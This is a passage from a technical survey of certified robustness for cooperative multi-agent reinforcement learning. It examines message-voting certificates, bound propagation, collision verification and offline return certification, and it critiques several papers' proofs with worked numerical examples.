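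With three corrupted messages the theory no longer applies, but AME still clearly outperformed the others. The proof is pessimistic because it assumes the base policy fails on every pair that includes a corrupted message. Three corrupted messages affect 18 pairs, but only three of those pairs contain no honest message, and the base policy may still act sensibly on the other 15. This may also explain why AME classified digits well when six of the eight messages were random. An attacker who knew how to make one false message override an honest one could do far more damage.

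Sun and colleagues treat their learned attacker as the worst case because reinforcement learning can in theory find the optimal attack. In practice, training may miss it, as it did for the attackers trained by Lin and Pham and their colleagues. The measured rewards are therefore upper bounds on the worst-case reward, even for one and two corrupted messages. Sun and colleagues also do not report how often the vote passed its check, so it is unclear how much of the discrete-action result the certificate covers.

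In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) use a network's gradients to attack the messages to which a victim is most sensitive. In almost all their scenarios, this did at least as much harm as picking messages at random. Attack experiments that fix the corrupted senders in advance can miss more harmful choices of messages. The counting proof covers every choice of C messages, because each choice touches the same number of subsets.

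The certificate does not clearly apply to the digit task. The proof compares subsets for a given history, so the agent's memory must not contain earlier false messages. In this task, each agent's recurrent network reads the messages and also generates the agent's next message, so a false message can enter an honest agent's memory and alter what it sends to everyone else. After one step, more than C messages may be wrong. The good results on this task are still evidence of empirical robustness.

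### Information that only one teammate has

In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) call AME a passive defence because the agent treats all messages alike. They object that relying on consensus stops an agent from using information that only one teammate has.

Suppose a pair of messages leads to the right action if at least one of them contains the location of the agent's food, and to a different action otherwise. With one informed teammate, 7 of the 28 pairs lead to the right action; with two, 13 do, and with three, 18 do. Certifying that action against two corrupted messages takes 14 votes, so at least three teammates must know the location. A vote count alone cannot avoid this requirement, because an agent that follows two informed teammates against the rest can also be misled by two corrupted messages.

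Yu and colleagues' alternative, ADMAC, uses evidence that AME ignores. For example, an agent that has already searched a location and found nothing can doubt a message that sends it back there. In ADMAC, the agent's own observation and memory give each action a score, and each message adds its own scores, multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. A separate network estimates the weight from the agent's observation, its memory and the message. Yu and colleagues train this network on about 300,000 examples, including clean messages, random messages and messages altered by a gradient attack. They label a message reliable if it favours the action the agent would most likely take without perturbations.

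They compared the methods on three tasks with five agents each, under Gaussian noise, the worst of ten random messages and two gradient attacks. AME gave some protection but performed poorly even without an attack, while ADMAC had the best overall results. One of the tasks, Treasure Hunt, is especially hard for AME because every useful location comes from a single sender. Each agent knows only the location of its own treasure, which only its teammates can collect.

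The attacks also went beyond AME's guarantee. Each agent receives four messages, so AME can tolerate at most one corrupted message, and only with k = 1. The attacker alters each message with probability p. At p = 0.3, a level that Yu and colleagues use to test ADMAC's components, the attacker corrupts two or more messages in 35% of decisions. The experiment fairly compares average performance, but it does not test AME's certificate.

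ADMAC has no certificate. Yu and colleagues prove that a larger weight increases the probability of the action that a message favours most, but nothing limits how wrong the weights can be. Their attacks choose each message to cause harm at a single step, so a learned attacker that plans ahead, like the one used against AME, could be stronger. They acknowledge that reliability is hard to judge when messages contain unique information, so ADMAC is less robust in the same situations where AME performs poorly.

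### Work since 2025

Recent papers apply similar ideas to teams of language models. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) considers a manager that gives subtasks to several agents, some of them malicious. For each subtask, the manager picks the answer most consistent with a large enough subset of the others. The guarantee holds only if malicious agents are a minority and honest answers cluster around the correct one. The second condition serves the same purpose as AME's vote check, but it is an assumption about the agents, while an AME agent can count its votes at every step.

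*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) lets each agent evaluate and filter its neighbours' answers, and gives conditions on the communication network under which honest agents contain the influence of faulty ones. A Byzantine agent is a faulty one that keeps taking part and may send anything. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead adds Gaussian noise to the neighbours' reports, so its certificate again covers only changes of limited size.

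*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) tries to detect faulty agents in teams of learned traffic-light controllers, using the agents' behaviour and how much teammates trust their messages. On a grid of 100 agents, with 10% of them attacked, a detector ranked a faulty agent as more suspicious than a healthy one 98.2% of the time for two types of attack. On a grid of 25 agents with altered observations, the figure was 84.3%. Such a detector could support AME's filtering step, but it offers no guarantee, and wrongly removing a message would weaken the certificate.

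*Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification* (2023) argues that assuming only a limited number of messages are wrong restricts defences in complex settings, and instead trains agents to have guaranteed lower bounds. If every message may be slightly wrong, as with noisy sensors across a whole team, AME has no clean subsets of messages to count.

### When the sender also acts on the error

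An attacker who perturbs one agent's observation also corrupts the messages that agent sends. AME covers these messages even if the perturbation is large, because the agent's message to each teammate counts as one of the C corrupted ones. Sun and colleagues accordingly include misinformation from malfunctioning sensors in their attacker model.

But an agent with a faulty sensor also acts on what it sees, which can put its teammates in a state the team would not have reached without the fault. The teammates' votes can still pass the check, because the honest messages describe the new state correctly. The lower bound on return no longer holds, because it assumes that the other agents follow their policies.

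The experiments in FoodCollector and InventoryManager could not reveal this problem, because agents there help each other only through messages and one agent's actions do not affect another's. In a StarCraft team like the one Lin and colleagues attacked, protecting the messages would do little about the loss of a fighting unit.

Other work from 2026 also distinguishes corrupted messages from corrupted actions. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) protects the learning process when a bounded number of communications are false, and acknowledges that this attacker is weaker than one whose agents may deviate in any way. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) studies attacks on actions, in which an unknown but fixed group of agents sees the team's planned joint action and may replace its own part before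 execution. The aim is to learn a team policy that does well against the worst replacement. The paper assumes a central policy for the whole team, so its setting does not involve messages between agents.

Action certificates and AME could work together if the attacker can perturb the observations of at most C agents. Suppose each victim has an action certificate for its base policy on every subset of messages. The perturbation then doesn't change the victim's suggestions from clean subsets, and AME protects its teammates from the messages it sends. If all the checks pass, the base policies could have produced the attacked episode without an attack, and the floor applies to the team return. If more than C agents have perturbed observations, counting corrupted messages no longer works, and a certificate has to limit how much each sender's message can change when its observation changes.

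## Computed bounds on the networks of several agents

Bound propagation can compute an interval for a sender's message when the sender's observation changes. Passing this interval through the receiver's network gives bounds on the receiver's action. The same calculation can continue through the environment to the next state and then the next observations, but the bounds tend to loosen at every step.

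When agents do not communicate, the method can bound each agent's network separately for a single step, without any extension. The bounds are deterministic, so they avoid the failure probabilities that add up over agents and steps in sampled certificates. Over several steps, however, each agent's observations depend on the other agents' earlier actions, so the calculation has to track all the networks together.

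### Two agents and one faulty sensor

Suppose two agents stand on a line at positions 0 and 1. At each step, each agent moves half of its observed distance towards the other. Agent 2's sensor is exact, but agent 1's reading has an error e of up to 0.1 in either direction. The new positions are

x1′ = x1 + ½(x2 − x1 + e) and x2′ = x2 + ½(x1 − x2).

After one step, agent 1 is at 0.5 + ½e₁, so its position is uncertain by 0.05, while agent 2 is exactly at 0.5. In the second step, agent 2 measures the distance correctly, but e₁ has shifted agent 1, so agent 2 ends up at 0.5 + ¼e₁, uncertain by 0.025. Agent 1 ends up at 0.5 + ¼e₁ + ½e₂, uncertain by 0.075.

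Interval arithmetic applied to the formulas as written gives agent 1 an uncertainty of 0.125 after two steps. It takes x1 as uncertain by 0.05 and the observed distance by 0.15, halves the second figure and adds the first. But x1 appears twice in the formula with opposite signs, so half of its uncertainty should cancel, and intervals cannot show this. The error then compounds:

| Steps | Agent 1, exact | Agent 1, naive intervals | Agent 2, exact | Agent 2, naive intervals |
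|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.275 | 25.8 | 0.225 | 25.3 |

Simplifying the first formula to ½x1 + ½x2 + ½e, and the second likewise, removes this error and gives the exact figures for both positions. Separate intervals for the two agents still lose information, because the agents drift together. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that the gap between the agents after any step is ½e in size, which is at most 0.05. After ten steps, the exact intervals for the two positions would allow a gap of 0.5, ten times the true maximum. Keeping each position as a formula in e₁, e₂ and so on would avoid this. With neural networks such formulas are only approximate, because a ReLU unit that may be on or off has no single linear formula.

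### Working backwards from a collision

*Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) presents ReBAR, a method based on the fact that whether two agents collide depends only on their relative position. The method assumes that each agent moves according to a known linear equation and is controlled by a ReLU network. It also assumes that each measured coordinate differs from the true one by at most a fixed amount, which is an ℓ∞ bound on the observation perturbation.

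They first show why computing forwards fails. In their example, one agent steers around a parked agent, and no simulated path touches the parked agent. The forward method encloses all the positions the moving agent could reach in one convex region. Since the moving agent can pass on either side, this region also contains the parked agent's position between the two routes. The check therefore fails although the controller is safe.

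ReBAR instead starts from the collision and computes the relative positions from which the two controllers could cause one at the next step. For each of several directions, it finds how far these unsafe positions extend by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit that could be either on or off adds a variable that is 0 or 1. The resulting limits form a convex polygon that contains every unsafe position.

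If the polygon lies inside the collision region, two agents that are apart now will be apart at the next step, and by induction at every later step. Analyzing one step is therefore enough for any horizon, just as the gap in the two-agent example stays below 0.05 however long the episode lasts. The induction assumes that the agents never leave the region of states that the programs cover.

In the main test, Dong and colleagues trained two networks to imitate a standard collision-avoidance algorithm, using a million examples from a 10 × 10 area. They then allowed position errors of up to 0.5, equal to an agent's radius. The calculation took 11.2 seconds and did not certify the pair. It found unsafe relative positions, especially with agent 2 below and to the right of agent 1, although the networks' mean squared error against the algorithm was only 0.001.

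The polygon can still be used to warn of possible collisions. Given uncertain estimates of the agents' positions, a small linear program checks in 1.4 milliseconds whether any possible relative position lies in the polygon. If none does, no collision can happen at the next step. Two million simulations found no unsafe position outside the polygon. The polygon also covers positions that no simulation marked as unsafe. Dong and colleagues count these as dangers that sampling missed, but some may be harmless, because the polygon has to be convex even if the true unsafe set is not.

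In the model, both networks receive the same noisy measurement of the joint state. An attacker who tampers with only one agent's sensor would give the two networks different measurements. To cover this attacker, the programs would need a separate error variable for each network, and the unsafe polygon would stay the same or grow.

For larger teams, ReBAR checks each pair of agents separately. In tests with 2 to 10 agents, whose networks had two hidden layers of 20 units, checking one pair took 200 to 322 seconds. Ten agents form 45 pairs, which would take up to four hours to check one after another, or about five minutes in parallel. Dong and colleagues had not trained these agents to avoid each other, so the tests measure running time, not safety.

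Checking pairs of agents is enough to rule out collisions because every collision involves two agents. But each network also observes the other eight agents, and the program for one pair must let those agents' positions vary freely, which can make the result pessimistic. The team return usually cannot be divided into pairs.

### Bounds through time for agents with memory

Agents with recurrent networks also need bounds on their memory. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) combines the environment's state and every agent's memory into one joint state. Its first method, bound propagation through time, starts with an interval for each entry of that state and uses the networks and the environment's equations to compute new intervals at each step up to the horizon. The method either proves that a property holds or returns "unknown".

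In a small example, they show how loose the intervals can be. A recurrent unit starts at z = 0, receives two inputs between 0 and 1, and updates its value to

z′ = ReLU(ReLU(x2 − x1) − (x1 + x2) + z).

The first term inside the brackets cannot exceed the second, so z stays at 0. With intervals, the first term can be 1 while the second is 0, so the upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step.

Their second method avoids this by writing all the steps into a single mixed-integer program. This is exact but much slower, so they use the intervals to shrink the program. If a ReLU unit's input is always positive or always negative within its interval, the unit needs no 0-or-1 variable. In Lunar Lander, a single-agent landing task with wind, intervals alone were enough to answer every question about the first two steps and one of three about the third. For ten steps, the combined method took 396 to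 553 seconds, compared with 1,392 to 2,241 for the program alone.

The multi-agent test was Simple Spread, in which two or four agents have to cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. Each agent had two recurrent layers of eight units and could start anywhere in a square. Hosseini and colleagues checked whether agent 1 reaches a landmark and stays there, and whether it keeps returning to one, with time limits of up to nine steps. Intervals alone settled none of these cases. The exact program settled all of them, but its running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

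They report that the formula for staying at a landmark held and the formula for returning to one failed. This cannot be right, because an agent that stays at a landmark also keeps returning to it. The two formulas are probably swapped, which would mean that agent 1 kept returning to landmarks but was not certain to stay at one.

The uncertainty in this test comes from the starting positions, not from altered observations. But the framework could cover observation perturbations, because it lets the next state be any member of a set. One can add the perturbation to the state and let it take any value within the limit at each step. With four agents that each observe 16 numbers, this adds 64 variables per step. If the rewards are piecewise linear, the state can also include their running total. A proof that this total ends above some value would certify the team's return against altered observations,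 while accounting for memory and the teammates' reactions. Hosseini and colleagues try neither extension.

Such a certificate would hold for every possible next state, whatever the outcome of chance events, while the tree search of Mu and colleagues covers only the random events in its simulator runs. But in a game like Traffic Junction, the certificate would have to assume that every car arrives at the worst moment.

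Hosseini and colleagues also verify properties with no time limit. They prove that no method can do this for every system, but it can be done for some by finding an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves. For one pole-balancing network, they proved in 5 to 12 seconds, depending on the permitted angle, that the pole stays up indefinitely. They tested invariants only on a single agent. ReBAR's induction also uses an invariant.

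### Estimating how often memory causes a bad action

Intervals on an agent's memory include combinations of values that no sequence of observations could produce. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) ask what share of the agent's feasible memories would make it take an undesired action given a fixed observation, rather than considering the worst case.

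They prove that computing this share exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any Boolean formula. When the observation is fixed and there is only one step, the memory is the input of an ordinary network, and earlier work had shown that measuring a network's set of unsafe inputs is #P-hard.

The method, RNN-ProVe, therefore estimates the share by sampling. During training, it records the agent's memory together with the environment's state. A classifier learns from these records which memories are feasible in a given state. The method then draws random memories, keeps those that the classifier accepts, and counts how often the policy takes the undesired action. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the margin. For a sampling margin of 2 percentage points and a failure probability of 0.05%, the method needs about 10,400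 accepted memories.

The table gives the estimated share of undesired actions at 99% confidence. For comparison, it includes results from a slower calculation that uses linear bounds on the network and from sampling without the classifier.

| Task | Linear bounds | Sampling without classifier | RNN-ProVe | Stated margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 1.44% | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.0% |
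| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 13.01% | 21.24% | 13.37% | 1.05% |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | timed out | 4.94% | 0.79% | 2.61% |
| BoxPushing, 10 × 10, two agents | – | – | 1.18% | 1.76% |
| BoxPushing, 20 × 20, two agents | – | – | 1.73% | 2.12% |

In the smallest task, including infeasible memories makes the estimate 17 times as high. The linear-bound calculation took 223 seconds on that task and 1,051 seconds on the 8 × 8 grid, while RNN-ProVe took a few hundredths of a second.

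In BoxPushing, two agents must push a large box together. Marzari and Marchesini check whether each agent pushes when it stands in front of the box. Both margins of error are larger than the estimates, so the true rates could be close to zero or as high as 2.9% and 3.9%.

The method checks each agent separately and reports the failure rate of the worst one. But the paper defines the team as failing if at least one agent fails, which can happen more often than the worst agent fails. If the two agents each fail for 1.73% of their memories, the team could fail up to 3.46% of the time, and a team of ten such agents could fail up to 17.3% of the time. The sum of the agents' rates would be a valid upper bound for the team.

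The stated margin also doesn't apply directly to the estimate, because the theorem measures error relative to the whole space of memory values, while the estimate is a share of the accepted memories only. On the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier accepted about 12.7% of the samples and made errors on 1.64% of its validation cases. If it is wrong about 1.64% of the whole space, that alone could put the estimated share off by nearly 13 percentage points, five times the stated margin.

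RNN-ProVe also does not certify agents against observation perturbations. It holds the current observation fixed and uses a classifier, trained on data collected without an attacker, to judge which memories are feasible. Altered observations can push the memory into states that never occurred in training, and the classifier would tend to discard these. Recording memories under attack would extend the estimate only to the attacks used. Even a correctly estimated failure rate of 1% would be an average over feasible memories, and an attacker could aim for the 1% that cause failure.

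### Training with relaxed networks

Computed bounds can also guide training. For a single agent, *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) describes a method that widens the gap between the lowest possible Q-value of the chosen action and the highest possible Q-value of every other action. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) also computes bounds on the Q-values of a policy that counters radio jamming, and notes that they allow robustness to be optimised directly during training.

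The training loss for a team that uses value decomposition could include one such term per agent, because each agent's choice depends only on its own network. This would enlarge the action certificates but would not bound the team return.

A search found no method that trains a team on computed bounds over its joint observations. Ahmed's path-finding recipe comes closest, but it relies on attacks and random noise instead.

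*ROMAX* (Sun, Kim and How, 2021) applies relaxation to a different threat, a harmful change in the other agents' behaviour. Each agent has a critic, a network that estimates its return from all agents' observations and actions. The agent should learn to act well even if the others choose the actions that minimise this estimate within a ball around their current actions.

Finding those actions exactly is intractable, so an earlier method, M3DDPG, takes a single gradient step towards them. The step may miss the worst actions, in which case the agent trains on too optimistic a value. ROMAX instead finds a value that is guaranteed to be no higher than the true minimum. It replaces each ReLU with linear limits. If a unit's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output can be anything that is at least 0, at least z and at most

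u(z − l)/(u − l).

For l = −1 and u = 2, an input of 0 may then produce any output from 0 to 0.67, although the real unit would output exactly 0. Minimising the critic over this larger set is a linear program, which a solver can handle quickly. Because the set includes the real network's behaviour, the result is a lower bound on the critic's true minimum.

During training, each agent maximises a weighted average of the critic's ordinary estimate and this lower bound. Sun, Kim and How do not train on the bound alone because it may be very loose early on, which would make training unstable. They tested the method on tasks that mix cooperation and competition, such as three predators chasing a faster prey, and report that it outperformed earlier methods.

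Observation perturbations are part of the motivation for ROMAX, but it does not bound their effect. The critic receives the true observations, and the agent chooses its own action from them. The bound covers a deceived teammate only if the teammate's new action stays inside the ball. A small change to an observation can cause a large change in action, so the ball's radius is a poor guide to how large a perturbation the agent can withstand. Bound propagation through each teammate's network could relate the two by computing how far the teammate's action can move for a given ε.

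The bound applies to the critic's estimate of the return, as do the bounds of the single-agent defence CARRL. If the critic is wrong about the effects of unusual joint actions, the true return may fall below the bound.

### Team size, horizon and known dynamics

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, July 2026) describes the verification of single decisions as the most mature part of the field. Only three of the verification methods in its table cover more than one step. The survey finds no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification, and lists agents with memory and teams of agents among the open problems.

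One open question is when separate checks of each agent are enough to guarantee the team's safety. They are enough if the team's only requirement is that every agent meets its own. But two agents can each follow a sensible rule for entering a narrow corridor and still block each other by entering from opposite ends at the same moment. Checking each pair would catch this. A requirement such as "at least two of the five agents stay on guard" needs a check of all five together, or stricter individual rules.

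Checking all the agents together quickly becomes computationally demanding. In Simple Spread, four agents have 64 recurrent units in total, so a nine-step program has up to 576 binary variables for these units alone. Episodes in Switch, the corridor game that Mu and colleagues certified by tree search, can last 100 steps. Interval methods can handle episodes this long, but their bounds may be far too loose by then, as the two-agent example shows. Marzari and colleagues note that bounds on a policy and its environment become more conservative as the horizon grows.

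The most restrictive requirement is a known model of the environment. ReBAR needs linear equations of motion, and the method of Hosseini and colleagues needs piecewise linear ones. Hosseini and colleagues replaced any trigonometric functions in their test environments with piecewise linear approximations, so their proofs apply only to the approximated environment unless the bounds also include the approximation error. The percentile bound of Kumar and colleagues needs only recorded returns from the smoothed team.

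A policy learned from a fixed dataset usually comes without such equations. One could fit a model to the data and propagate bounds through it, but the result would certify the policy only in that model. A certificate for the real environment would also need a bound on the model's error at each step, which would widen the intervals as sensor error does. The data provide the least information about this error for states and actions that they rarely contain.

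## Certifying a policy from recorded data alone

The percentile bound of Kumar and colleagues requires only the smoothed policy's returns without an attack and no model of the environment, so the data need not include the states an attacker would force the policy into. Without fresh episodes, those clean returns have to be estimated by off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected by other policies. Yao and Du (2023) proposed this combination in the preprint *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their estimate of the clean return is sound in outline, but their derivation of the return under attack from that estimate contains an error. A short argument from the theorem of Kumar and colleagues can replace that step.

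### Estimating a return from another policy's data

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) starts from the simplest method, importance sampling. It multiplies the return of each recorded episode by the product, over all steps, of π(a|s)/π_D(a|s), where π is the policy to evaluate and π_D is the policy that collected the data. The average of these weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of π's expected return if, in every state, π_D has some chance of taking any action that π might take.

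These products can become enormous. Suppose the environment has one state and two actions, the data come from a policy that picks each action half the time, and the smoothed policy picks action a in 90% of steps. Each recorded a multiplies the weight by 1.8, so the weight of a 20-step episode can reach about 127,000. Jiang and Xie's error bound grows with the square root of the ratio of the largest weight to the number of episodes. Ignoring constants, bringing that bound down to a tenth of the return range would require about 13 million episodes, although a few hundred transitions would be enough to learn this environment.

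The distribution corrector avoids the product. It is the ratio

w(s, a) = d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a),

where d^π(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the policy would spend in state s taking action a, and d^D(s, a) is the share of the pair in the data. The policy's value is then the average of w(s, a)·r over the recorded transitions. Here value means the discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ, which puts it on the scale of a single reward. In the example, w is 1.8 for action a and 0.2 for the other action, however long the episode. If only a pays a reward of 1, the estimate is 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, which is correct.

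The corrector treats two visits to the same state as interchangeable, so the recorded state must contain everything that affects the future. For a cooperating team, the data would have to include the true state, because each agent observes only part of it. Jiang and Xie note that importance sampling does not need a complete state and also works under partial observation.

### The CoinDICE interval

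The dataset does not contain d^π, so an algorithm has to find the corrector indirectly. Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *CoinDICE*, use the expression

(1 − γ) E[Q(s₀, a₀)] + E_D[w(s, a)(r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))],

where the first average is over starting states and the second over recorded transitions. The actions a₀ and a′ come from the policy under evaluation. If Q is that policy's true value function, the bracket averages to zero for every recorded pair and the first term is the policy's value. If w is the true corrector, all the Q terms cancel, whatever Q is, and only the average of w·r remains. The algorithm searches for the w that maximises the expression and the Q that minimises it. It never uses the action probabilities of the policy that collected the data.

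CoinDICE computes a confidence interval for a policy's value by reweighting the n recorded transitions and recomputing the value. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest value over all weightings whose statistical distance from equal weights is at most ξ/n, where ξ is 3.84 for a 95% interval. For the average of n independent numbers with standard deviation s, this method would give the textbook interval of ±1.96 s/√n.

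This confidence level is exact only in the limit of infinite data. Dai and colleagues also prove a finite-data version, which requires a much larger ξ and adds a margin κ at each end. Even with the simplest function classes their formula allows, which have a VC dimension (a measure of complexity) of 1 each, and with its unspecified constant c set to zero, 95% confidence from 10,000 transitions requires ξ of about 448. This makes the interval roughly eleven times as wide. Neural networks have far higher complexity. Dai and colleagues call the finite-data version conservative and use the asymptotic one in their experiments. Jiang and Xie warn against relying on asymptotic results in this field, because they can hide factors that grow exponentially with the horizon.

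The margin κ also depends on how well the data cover the policy's behaviour. It is proportional to M, which the main text lists as a universal constant but the appendix defines to grow with the largest value of the corrector. If that value is 10 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, κ is at least 0.82 with 10,000 transitions, so the interval excludes almost nothing. With a million transitions, κ can be as small as about 0.011.

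Another error always goes in the unsafe direction. Dai and colleagues replace the conditions that define d^π, one for every state-action pair, with conditions on a smaller set of features. Maximising under fewer conditions can only raise the estimated value, by up to twice the error with which the features can represent the true Q, so a lower bound on the raised value may exceed the true value. They assume this representation error is zero in their analysis and note that one can add it back.

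They tested the intervals by drawing 200 datasets for each setting and measuring what share of the intervals contained the true value. In two small discrete environments, FrozenLake and Taxi, this share was closer to the stated confidence than it was for intervals based on importance sampling. In Reacher, where a simulated robot arm moves to a target, the share was below the stated confidence, which they attribute to imperfect optimisation. The reference value for Reacher was also an estimate, the median from many networks trained on off-policy data.

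### The outer loop over noise draws

Yao and Du apply CoinDICE to a smoothed policy. They draw a series of Gaussian noise vectors, add them to the states the policy observes, and run CoinDICE on the resulting policy to get a confidence interval for its value. They do this for m noise series, average the lower ends of the intervals, and subtract a margin for the randomness of the noise.

For the final bound to hold, all m intervals have to be correct. If each is correct with probability c, Yao and Du give the probability that all are as c^m, which is 37% for c = 0.99 and m = 100. This assumes independent errors, but the intervals all come from the same dataset, so they would tend to fail or succeed together. Without assuming independence, adding up the failure probabilities bounds the chance of any failure at 100 × 1% = 100%, which guarantees nothing. To be 95% sure of all 100 intervals this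 way, each would have to hold with probability 99.95%, which makes an asymptotic interval about 35% longer than at 99%.

The margin for the randomness of the noise is a more serious problem. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the range of values a policy can have across noise draws. Yao and Du instead use the length of the confidence interval, which only measures the uncertainty about the value for one draw. Suppose half the draws give a value of 0.2 and half give 0.8, and each interval extends 0.005 either side of the correct value. With 100 draws and a 5% failure probability, their margin is 0.0012, but the average of 100 such values has a standard deviation of 0.03. The lower bound would then exceed the true mean of 0.5 about 38% of the time. Using the full range of 0 to 1 would give a valid margin of 0.12.

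The outer loop is unnecessary, however. A policy that adds fresh noise at every step is a stochastic policy, and CoinDICE only has to sample the policy's actions in the recorded states. A single run that draws new noise for each sampled action gives an interval for the smoothed policy directly, without the power of m or the extra margin.

Yao and Du do nearly this in a faster variant for linear function approximation, which averages the m noisy policies into one and runs CoinDICE once. They argue that the result equals the average of the m separate results. Their proof treats the weights and value functions of all m runs as the same, although each run optimises its own.

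The average return of several policies can differ from the return of their averaged policy. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for moving twice in the same direction, and the state records its first move. One noise draw produces a policy that always goes left, and another produces a policy that always goes right. Both policies have a return of 1, so their average return is 1. The averaged policy picks a direction at random at each step, so its expected return is 0.5. A deployed smoothed policy also draws new noise at each step, so 0.5 is the correct figure. The variant is therefore better suited to certification than the loop it was meant to speed up, as long as it averages enough noise draws to approximate the smoothed policy.

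### What the experiments measured

Yao and Du collected data with several policies in CartPole, HalfCheetah and Reacher. They trained a policy on each dataset with BCQ, an offline method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, and ran their algorithm on the trained policy. The intervals were about as long as those of CROP, the method of Wu and colleagues, which uses fresh episodes. The intervals became shorter as the dataset grew in all three environments. Training the policy with CQL, another offline method, made no significant difference.

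A shorter interval locates the clean return more precisely but does not show that the policy withstands larger perturbations. For example, a policy that never earns any reward could have an interval of almost zero length. Yao and Du do not report how often their intervals contain the true value, which Dai and colleagues measured.

In CartPole, Yao and Du also trained a policy on data in which they had replaced some observations with attacked ones. This policy's interval was 0.0161 long per step, compared with 0.0648 for a policy trained on clean data, but the policy earned less reward per step. Over a full episode of 200 steps, the clean-data policy's interval amounts to an uncertainty of about 13 points out of 200.

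The linear variant replaces the recorded rewards with predictions from a linear reward model fitted to random features of the data. The resulting interval describes the predicted rewards, so an interval for the real return would also have to include the model's error.

### From the clean return to the return under attack

Yao and Du prove a bound on the smoothed policy's return without an attack. The bound does not include the size of the attacker's perturbation, and the ε in their margin is a failure probability. To account for an attack, they use the percentile theorem in CROP.

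CROP applies the theorem to the sorted returns of m noisy episodes. Yao and Du propose sorting "the m smoothed return values" instead, but their algorithm produces no episode returns. Each CoinDICE run estimates a mean return, which varies much less than the return of a single episode. Suppose the smoothed policy wins 80% of its games, with a return of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. All 100 estimates would be close to 0.8, so every percentile would be about 0.8. The percentile certificate would then guarantee a median return of about 0.8 against an attacker with B = σ. The correct calculation uses the 16th percentile of the game results, which is 0. Under such an attack, the guaranteed win rate is only 44%, so the median game may be a loss.

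CROP has another bound that needs only the mean. Let J_max and J_min be the highest and lowest possible returns. Wu and colleagues show that the mean return of a smoothed policy can change by at most

(J_max − J_min) √(2/π) · ε√H/σ

when an attacker alters every observation by up to ε for H steps. They write that the bound is "too loose to have any practical usage".

Part of the bound's looseness is avoidable. The proof multiplies the full range of the return by the average size of the noise. Subtracting the midpoint of that range from the return doesn't change how the return varies, but it halves its largest absolute value and so halves the bound.

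The theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives a better bound from the same information. Rescale the return to lie between 0 and 1 and, after each episode, toss a coin that lands heads with that probability. The overall probability of heads equals the mean return. The theorem covers any yes-or-no event, including random ones, so it applies to the coin. If the clean mean is μ, the mean under attack is therefore at least

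Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) − B/σ),

even if the attacker adapts during the episode. This is a consequence of the theorem, not a formula that Kumar and colleagues state for general returns. The table compares the bounds for a clean mean of 0.9, σ = 0.2 and episodes of 200 steps.

| ε per step | Bound of Wu and colleagues | With half the constant | Bound from the coin argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
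| 0.005 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 0.02 | none | 0.34 | 0.45 |

An offline certificate for the mean then comes from running CoinDICE on the smoothed policy, rescaling the lower end of its interval to the range from 0 to 1, and using that value as μ. If the estimate is 0.9 and the interval extends 0.05 on either side, then μ is 0.85, and the guaranteed mean at ε = 0.005 is 0.75 instead of the 0.82 obtained with μ = 0.9.

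CoinDICE estimates a discounted value with no final step, so the attacker's total budget would be unlimited. Cutting off the sum after 500 steps makes this budget finite. With γ = 0.99, the later rewards contribute at most 0.7% of the range, so one can subtract this amount from μ and set B = ε√500.

The certificate is only as reliable as the CoinDICE interval. With the asymptotic interval, the certificate's stated confidence is approximate, with an unknown error for any given dataset.

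### Estimating the whole distribution of returns

A policy that always scores 0.9 has the same mean as one that scores 1 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the other. The coin argument uses only the mean, so its guarantee must also hold for the second policy, and at ε = 0.005 that guarantee is 0.82. If we knew that every clean episode scored 0.9, the theorem would guarantee 0.9 at any budget. Kumar and colleagues use the full distribution of returns by applying their bound at every reward level.

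Recent methods estimate this distribution from other policies' data, using a recursion that needs only single transitions. The probability that the return from a state and action is at most z equals the average probability that the return from the next state and action is at most (z − r)/γ. For example, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1, the return is at most 10 if the return from the next step is at most (10 − 1)/0.9 = 10. If the algorithm draws the next action with fresh smoothing noise, the recursion gives the distribution for the smoothed policy.

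*A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* (2025) develops the approach for data collected by a different policy. In *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train deep networks to predict the quantiles of the return. They show that estimating the full distribution takes no more data than conventional methods need to estimate the mean. This doesn't provide a certificate, which needs a lower confidence bound on a particular percentile.

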